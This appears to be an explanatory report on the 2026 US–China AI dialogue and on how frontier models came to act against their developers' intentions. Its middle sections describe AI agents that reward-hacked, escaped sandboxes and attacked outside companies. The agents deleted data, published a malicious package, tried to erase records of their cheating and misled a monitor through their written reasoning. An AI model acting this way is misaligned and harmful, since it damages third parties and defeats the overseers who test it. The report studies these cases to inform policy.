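# The three AI risks reported for the 2026 US–China dialogue: unexpected model behavior, autonomous weapons, and non-state attackers using open models

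## The May 2026 report and the meetings that followed

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), after about two years without a formal exchange. In early May, a week before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering such talks. It named three dangers the talks could address: AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Other outlets soon treated the three as a settled agenda, but neither government seems to have published them as one. It is therefore useful to distinguish the newspaper's report from what officials said and what commentators inferred.

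### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers shape its behavior through training rather than writing it line by line, and the model sometimes shows "unexpected behavior", meaning it does something that neither its developer nor its user asked for or foresaw. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to work through a task over many steps. Its mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's bad answers because they are actions. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system.

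An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. "Military AI" is a much broader term that also covers, for example, software that sorts intelligence for an officer who then decides what to do. Officials on both sides have mostly spoken about human control in general, and their statements are easy to misread as promises about weapons.

A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist organization. The "open-source tools" in the news reports are mostly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can use training, filters and monitoring to try to stop it from helping with harmful requests, and can cut off a customer who abuses it. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the company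 can no longer monitor them or cut them off. The worry is uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from using the model.

### What the Journal reported

The article, by the Journal's Lingling Wei, appeared on Wednesday, May 6, and cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter". Its opening lines, which appear in OODA Loop's *U.S. and China Pursue Guardrails to Stop AI Rivalry*, describe Washington and Beijing as "weighing the launch of official discussions" and "considering" whether to put AI on the summit agenda.

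The sentence about the three risks is just as tentative. As the analyst Kyle Chan quoted it, the sentence lists them as things the talks could address and joins them with "or", so talks on any one of them would have fitted the description. The fullest summary, Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*, replaces "or" with "and" but keeps "could", and attributes the list to the same unnamed people. The only official it cites by name from the article is Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who said that China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risk but did not commit to any particular subject.

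A short Reuters item from the same day, *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (Arámburo, 2026), repeated the news of possible talks but did not mention the three risks. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the news. The list of risks therefore comes only from one newspaper's anonymous sources.

Later accounts were less cautious. The Decoder's article is titled *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, but its text says the two countries "are planning regular meetings" on the three risks. After the summit, The Wire China wrote that American media had reported the three as the AI topics "scheduled for discussion at the summit", though it added that nobody had confirmed this officially. The Journal had linked the risks to a possible series of talks, not to the summit, and the two presidents had yet to settle AI's place on the summit agenda.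 The Wire China's version therefore changed both where the risks would be discussed and how certain that discussion was.

Much of the rest of the Journal's article proved accurate. The summit took up AI, a dialogue followed, and the official Wei had named as the American lead did lead it. That is a fair reason to trust the list as an account of what people close to the planning had in mind in early May. The list is much weaker evidence of what negotiators later raised.

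### Who leads each side

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has led the US side from the start. As of May 6, China had not yet named his counterpart, though Liao Min, a vice finance minister, had taken part in discussions about setting up a channel. By September, China's lead was He Lifeng, the vice premier who also leads the Chinese side of the trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry named He and Bessent as the two leads at a briefing on September 24, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

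Bessent and He are economic officials, and neither runs a military or technical agency. According to The Decoder, Rush Doshi, who led the American side in the earlier talks under President Joe Biden, said Beijing limited what those talks could accomplish by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. A vice premier has far more political weight than a ministry delegation, but it is unclear from the public statements whether anyone working with Bessent and He can discuss how to test a model.

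Experts from the two countries have also been meeting unofficially, in what diplomats call a Track II dialogue. Digital Watch, again summarizing the Journal, mentions exchanges between Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research executive, and Chinese counterparts from Tsinghua University and major AI companies. Participants said they focused on the safety of frontier models, technical guardrails and strategic stability.

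### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited China from May 13 to 15. On May 19 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments. As reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo spoke of developing AI and improving its governance but named no risks. Bessent, however, described talks aimed at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements and thought they could begin within four to eight weeks.

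They took about four months. Reuters reported on July 21 that a dialogue was in preparation, and Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection to lead the agenda when Xi came to Washington in September. The Journal's list had not included intellectual property.

The first exchange came on Sunday, September 20, when Bessent and He met in New York at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. Bessent called the talks a success in Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Bessent also said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the eighth round of the trade consultations and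 said it had included the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism. The ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) that follow-up work would also stay under that mechanism. The two countries thus began discussing AI as part of a trade negotiation that also covered tariff cuts.

Xi's state visit to Washington took place from September 23 to 25. Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese readout (the government's published summary of the talks), as reported by Stan (2026) in *'Always under human control'*. The formal result is item seven of eight in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two sides set up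 a China–US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

The White House account is nearly the same as the Chinese one, down to the phrase about risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) quotes it in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and the White House said the two sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The timing of the next meeting also differs slightly. It was to take place "by November" in Berkowitz's account of the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

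Neither government's passage on the AI dialogue mentions weapons. The Chinese list separately includes, outside its eight numbered items, a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Trump was lukewarm about going further and said at the time that new guardrails might make the United States lose its lead.

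On September 28 a journalist asked Guo whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo answered that China wanted to keep talking to the United States but regarded the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Bessent gave the clearest account of the dialogue's purpose on November 10, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". In the same speech,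 Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on November 19, in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese readout, published in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes one sentence from Xi on AI, saying that the two countries should guard against its security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Its only mention of AI from Trump is a call for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Trump told NBC News that day that both leaders thought some guardrails, at least at a minimal level, were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (B.T., *Trump*, 2026, citing Reuters).

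The next day Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

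A fourth meeting should follow in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit of major economies in Miami.

### Whether the November round took place

There seems to be no public record that the talks took place. On November 17, the headline of EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described them as upcoming. Bessent had said a week earlier that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which could mean that a session would be held there or just that the two presidents would push the dialogue forward. The Chinese readout of that meeting mentions no session, and Bessent did not mention one in the CNBC remarks, reported by AsiaOne, about what Trump and Xi had agreed.

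The lack of an announcement is some evidence that He and Bessent did not hold a full round in November. If they had, one of them would probably have said so by early December, since both sides had an interest in showing progress. After the New York exchange in September, Bessent spoke to reporters the same day and the Chinese Commerce Ministry confirmed the AI dialogue within four days. They may instead have counted talks on the sidelines of the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, or let the date slip toward Miami.

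### The three subjects in official statements

The table compares the three subjects the Journal reported with officials' public statements. "Indirectly" means that the wording is broad enough to cover a subject without naming it.

| Date (2026) | Statement | Unexpected model behavior | Autonomous weapons | Non-state attackers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Bessent, on the Beijing summit | No | No | Yes: keeping powerful models from them | aisafetychina |
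| May 19 | Chinese foreign ministry | No | No | No | Xinhua |
| September 24 | Chinese Commerce Ministry | No | No | No | Global Times |
| September 23–25 | Xi, in the Chinese readout | Indirectly: human control | Indirectly: human control | Indirectly: "misuse and abuse" | Stan |
| September 25–26 | Both governments, on setting up the dialogue | Indirectly: AI incidents | No | No | Berkowitz; China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
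| November 10 | Bessent, in New York | Indirectly: testing before release | Indirectly: human judgment | No | The Straits Times |
| November 19 | Xi, in the Chinese readout | Indirectly: human control | Indirectly: human control | Indirectly: security risks | Xiong |
| November 20 | Bessent, on CNBC | No | Yes, in part: no autonomy for major military actions | No | AsiaOne |

Both clear matches are statements Bessent made six months apart, and no statement here names all three subjects. The words "unexpected behavior", the first item on the Journal's list, appear in none of them, although a channel for AI incidents would make little sense if nobody expected models to misbehave. November 20 is marked "in part" because Bessent spoke of launching major military operations, which might not include a small drone that picks its own target.

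Bessent also said on CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. This resembles the risk from open-source tools that the Journal reported, but Bessent raised it as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead, not as a subject for the dialogue.

The Chinese statements are harder to interpret because "human control" could mean control over a model that acts outside its developer's instructions or over a weapon that chooses its own targets, and Beijing has not said which it means. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", which aisafetychina took as a sign that China might accept more safety subjects than the one Bessent had named.

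## How AI models come to act against their developers' intentions

The first danger on the Journal's list, unexpected model behavior, soon had well-documented examples. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that models had broken into outside organizations' computers during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic also published long accounts of what went wrong, which let readers trace most of the path from a flaw in training to a break-in.

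### How training can reward the wrong thing

Late in training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The grader, usually a program or another AI model, can score only what it can measure, such as whether software passes its tests, but the developer wants something broader, such as software that works. A reward that differs from the developer's intention in this way is called misspecified. A model that gets the reward without doing the intended job is said to be "reward hacking".

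Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a small case from tests by the security startup Gray Swan, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

A hypothetical example shows how training could produce an agent like that. Suppose the grader gives 1 point if the agent frees 8,000 megabytes within the time limit, and 0 points otherwise. A careful agent checks who needs each file and reaches the target in 30% of attempts, for an average reward of 0.3. A careless agent deletes the biggest file it can find and succeeds in 90% of attempts, for an average reward of 0.9. The other team's lost work does not lower the agent's reward, because the grader does not measure it.

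Say the model starts out careless in 1% of its attempts. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each method by its average reward and then rescales the two so that they add up to 100%. Since 0.9 is three times 0.3, the odds of carelessness triple every round:

odds of carelessness after n rounds = 3ⁿ ÷ 99

After five rounds the odds are 243 to 99, so the model is careless 71% of the time. After ten rounds it is careless 99.8% of the time. Real training is slower and noisier but has the same tendency. This can happen without any ill will toward the other team.

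The developer could add a check that catches a fraction q of the careless deletions and scores them zero. Carelessness then scores 0.9 × (1 − q) on average, which is still more than 0.3 until the check catches more than two-thirds of cases. If every file in the storage area is in use, the task is impossible and the careful agent always scores zero, so carelessness scores higher on average unless the check catches every case. A better fix is to reward the agent for stopping and reporting that it cannot do the job. If stopping scores 0.5, a check that catches 45% of careless deletions is enough to make honesty the better strategy.

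### From training to real systems

OpenAI found a similar pattern when it reviewed the training of the models behind its July incident. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a reward, which reinforced the behavior. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a mock social media site, but the site's interface offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time.

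Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and probing of the surrounding computer systems also became more common in at least one of those runs. OpenAI pointed out that most of the cheating was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites, and that people often want an agent to find shortcuts. That makes it hard to decide which shortcuts a grader should penalize.

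The best experimental evidence that such habits can carry over into attacks comes from Anthropic, which built a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident in the late summer. Anthropic tested eight of its production models in the simulation, and none attacked. It also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged reward hacking, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. Anthropic had made the attack easy on purpose, so the result measures willingness to attack rather than skill.

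The problem gets worse when models work over many steps. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to deviate from the intended path when their task was harder and when they had longer to work on it. When Anthropic tested a reminder to stay within the task, the model stopped its attack in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three further turns of its own activity separated the reminder from the decision.

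The environment a model runs in determines whether its unintended behavior affects outsiders. Developers usually test hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines, and switch off some safeguards to measure what the model can do. This is safe only while the model cannot reach systems outside the sandbox.

### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find a weakness in a program and build a working attack on it. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release. Neither was supposed to have access to the open internet.

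The trouble had started in May, when agents that could not find the files they needed during training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant for distributing software. One note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and answered. By May 26 some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some cases. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control over it. The company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

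The next day agents found another way out. They inferred that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13 they used exposed login details and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its production servers, and they copied four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An early account by the public radio station WUWM (2026) said Hugging Face caught the agents before they got the answers, but OpenAI's later report describes one agent reading ten protected rows of a dataset used to evaluate models.

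Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI detected a problem of its own on July 19, when agents were interfering with its internal systems. On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized that this was probably the same incident. OpenAI told the public a day later. For nine days, Hugging Face had no way of knowing that the attack came from another company's test. If the two companies had been in rival countries, Hugging Face might well have suspected a government, which is one argument for the warning channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up.

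According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face first asked two of Anthropic's Claude models to analyze its logs of the intrusion, but both refused because the logs included real attack commands. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing developer Z.ai, which did not have such limits. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, treats this as a sign of how closely the two countries' AI sectors depend on each other. Analyzing logs is a smaller role than helping to contain the attack, which some accounts credit GLM with doing.

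OpenAI concluded that the models had shown "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", which combined impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. The agents' message board supports this, since unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed there but only 22% of the test. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products could make such behavior more than 100 times rarer. However, the combination of conditions was more unusual than the individual factors behind the behavior. Cheating had been rising in training well before any agent reached Hugging Face, and several people at OpenAI had seen warning signs.

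### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had found three break-ins by the next day. It could reach only two of the victims at first, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

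All four incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but gave it no list of off-limits systems. Because of a misconfiguration, the models did have internet access.

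The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that the task was impossible, and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's setup kept the quit command from working. It tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it entered a stranger's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. In its written reasoning, the model nearly always treated the machines it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the others, but has also studied this one less.

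In another exercise, the environment shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours. The model searched for it, reached the internet, and checked repeatedly whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet and broke into an outside company's system. Later it recognized a real company's name and stopped. Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign in July, but when it replayed the moment many times, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. When the instructions allowed it to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

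In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account, although it had recognized that the website was real. When researchers paused the run at various points and questioned the model, 89% of its answers identified the company as real and 75% claimed that it had permission to be there. When asked who had given that permission, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not allowed. Further evidence that the site was real made little difference to its behavior. A notice that access was forbidden reduced how often it continued engaging with the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced this to zero.

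Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the worst. The model published a malicious software package in the public repository that most Python programmers use. It even looked for money to pay for a phone number so that it could open an account there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to get into that firm's database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

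Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned that everything around it was simulated and never seriously reconsidered. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the decision with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often, in roughly 45% of them. The model reliably refrained from uploading the package to the public internet only when it was told outright that the machine was live there.

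These experiments changed Anthropic's explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the fit between a model's behavior and its developer's intentions. In September it withdrew that judgment and admitted it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now saw recklessness in the models, as well as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The later account deserves more weight because it rests on experiments as well as the models' own words, and because it is less flattering to Anthropic.

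The cause is less certain at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in training, but they did not become more common as training went on, as they would be expected to if the cause were simply a misspecified reward. Anthropic does regret one decision it made while training Mythos 5. It left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it suspected them of making the model lazy. A version later trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

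The problem has since shrunk but not disappeared. In simulated exercises modeled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The program that ran these exercises tried to provoke bad behavior, so the comparison between models is more informative than the percentages themselves. The newer models also caused severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which was true in these exercises.

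### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed its case on August 5 (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that let the model reach the internet (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anonymous sources told The Information that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems (cited in Reuters, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*). Meta maintained that the model had not escaped from a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack. The company would not give more details, so it is hard to judge what instructions the model had or whether it ever had reason to stop.

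Google's case happened in May but became public only on September 18, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) explains that Irregular had told Gemini models to retrieve information from a fictional company. The environment was open to the internet by mistake, and the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Gemini got into three companies' systems with login details it had found or guessed. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that in each case the model stopped when it realized it had reached a real company, according to *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Irregular said that all the affected laboratories knew about the problem by late July.

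Adkins concluded that "the model acted appropriately", and Google gave this as its reason for not disclosing the incident. Stopping was better than what Opus 4.7 did, but Anthropic's research model also stopped on its own, and the replays suggested that this was luck. Google does not appear to have published a comparable test, so its judgment is based on three good outcomes.

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved the same contractor, and at least some shared a fault, so they are weak evidence of how often sandboxes fail across the industry. They are better evidence of how models behave when a sandbox fails, because several models from different developers went outside sandboxes that didn't contain them.

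### Cheating rates and an outside review

The companies that disclosed these break-ins are all American, and the sources for this report include no similar disclosure by a Chinese developer. The difference may be due as much to which companies test their models and publish the results as to how the models behave.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

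Open-weight models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, as were those from the American company Nvidia. A developer's nationality does not predict much, since the cheating rates of two Google models differ by more than 50 percentage points. Even a rate of 4.1% means that an agent cheats about once in every 24 runs, so a product with millions of users would produce many cases of cheating.

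A low rate of cheating also doesn't guarantee a low risk of disaster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind was very unlikely. METR assessed that argument in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

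The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The review was light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though METR said it had not changed any of its conclusions. If the main reassurance is that models are not capable enough, it will not last long at the present rate of progress.

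### Mistake, recklessness or deception

The type of failure behind each incident matters a good deal for policy. A mistaken model misreads its setting and does something that would be acceptable if its reading were correct. Clearer instructions or a properly closed sandbox would mostly solve this problem. A reckless model continues its task despite evidence that it may do harm. A deceptive model tries to mislead the people or programs that oversee it, which is the hardest failure to handle because it undermines the evidence overseers rely on. The table classifies the incidents by these types, and the classifications are judgments based on what the developers published.

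| Incident | Mistaken about the setting | Reckless | Deceptive toward overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes, toward automated graders |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Yes | In part | No sign |
| Anthropic: research model | Yes | In part | Weak hints |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | About permission only | Yes | No sign |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Doubtful | Yes | Weak hints |
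| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google: Gemini | Yes | Unclear | No sign |

The evidence for recklessness is strong, and for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 it includes controlled replays. Mistakes contributed to most of the cases involving Irregular. But a mistake is a poor excuse when the model avoided finding out the truth, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

The clearest deception is in the OpenAI case, where some agents tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide their cheating from the grader. They wrote about these plans openly in their reasoning. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors used, and it found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. Their aim was still a good score, as in the storage example, and they treated the grader as another obstacle to it.

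The signs at Anthropic are weaker. Mythos 5 admitted that it might be doing harm in 27% of answers when researchers told it that its answer was private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity sometimes found signs that it took the environment to be real while it was writing that the environment was simulated. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive, and it found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

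Other tests suggest that models do not reliably report their own cheating. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated on cyber tasks and that most did not admit it when asked. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported that the models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts. The institute cautioned that cheating does not prove a humanlike intention to deceive.

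In August the institute reported a more troubling case from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet, and that this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Misconfigured sandboxes, which feature in so many of the other cases, therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents from both companies had behaved deceptively. The AI Incident Database, in an entry listed under Google DeepMind, describes agents that deceived outsiders, also in service of a task, by impersonating employees to request information about a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI.

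A model's written reasoning can mislead the people monitoring it even when the model does not intend to deceive them. Anthropic ran the records of the Mythos 5 incident through one of its monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model to look for dangerous behavior. When the records included Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor accepted the claim that everything was simulated and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

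## Rules and tests for unexpected behavior in the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China appears to have a binding national rule written for models that act against their developers' intentions. China has a detailed voluntary framework, parts of which a regulator can make compulsory. The United States has a federal testing center and voluntary commitments from six leading companies. If the two governments exchange testing practices, these are the main resources each can draw on.

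### China's framework and standards

The main Chinese document is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025. It is the work of TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response center. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. The framework covers nearly thirty risks and proposes technical countermeasures, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* adds that it has recommendations for every stage of an AI system's life cycle.

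The framework has a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, and the first concerns loss of control. It recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), by Christina Knight and Scott Singer, notes that the framework also warns that AI could copy itself until people can no longer control it. An emergency stop helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only after it had happened, so a stop button alone would not have prevented it.

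Nobody enforces the framework itself, but Chinese officials tend to turn such guidance into standards quickly. The first version dates from 2024, and within four months TC260 had drawn up a plan of the standards it would need. Ten days after the second version appeared, the committee invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI systems by their level of intelligence, use, and scale of use.

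Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for a Chinese audience. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later. The CAC's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, also mentions international cooperation. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the framework's passages on loss of control are better evidence of Chinese experts' worries than a diplomatic text would be.

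The CAC's binding rules have mostly served to control politically sensitive content, and the measures that followed the framework only partly change that. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued a national safety standard for generative AI services, which took effect on November 1. A note in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expresses doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

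China has also updated its rules to cover humanlike AI and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The concern about humanlike AI is that users will become dependent on it. The OpenClaw rules are more relevant to unexpected behavior, since OpenClaw can browse the web and open databases without a person watching. Outside government, the safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai produced a voluntary framework in November 2026 for managing the risks of open-weight models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

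### The Shanghai laboratory's tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institution, has done some of the most detailed Chinese testing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), published in July 2025, covers eight Chinese models, nine American and one French. The researchers examined seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents.

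One scheme uses a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable outcomes. A developer can release a model in the green zone, short of the yellow line, with routine monitoring. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release.

No model crossed a red line, and the summary reports none past the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. Most crossed it for persuasion, but only Claude Sonnet 4 did so in conversations with human participants, where it shifted opinions 63% of the time. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks, and they gave no rating for collusion.

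The red-line result is only partly reassuring because the researchers acknowledged that current methods could not establish whether a model had crossed the red lines for deception, uncontrolled research and self-replication.

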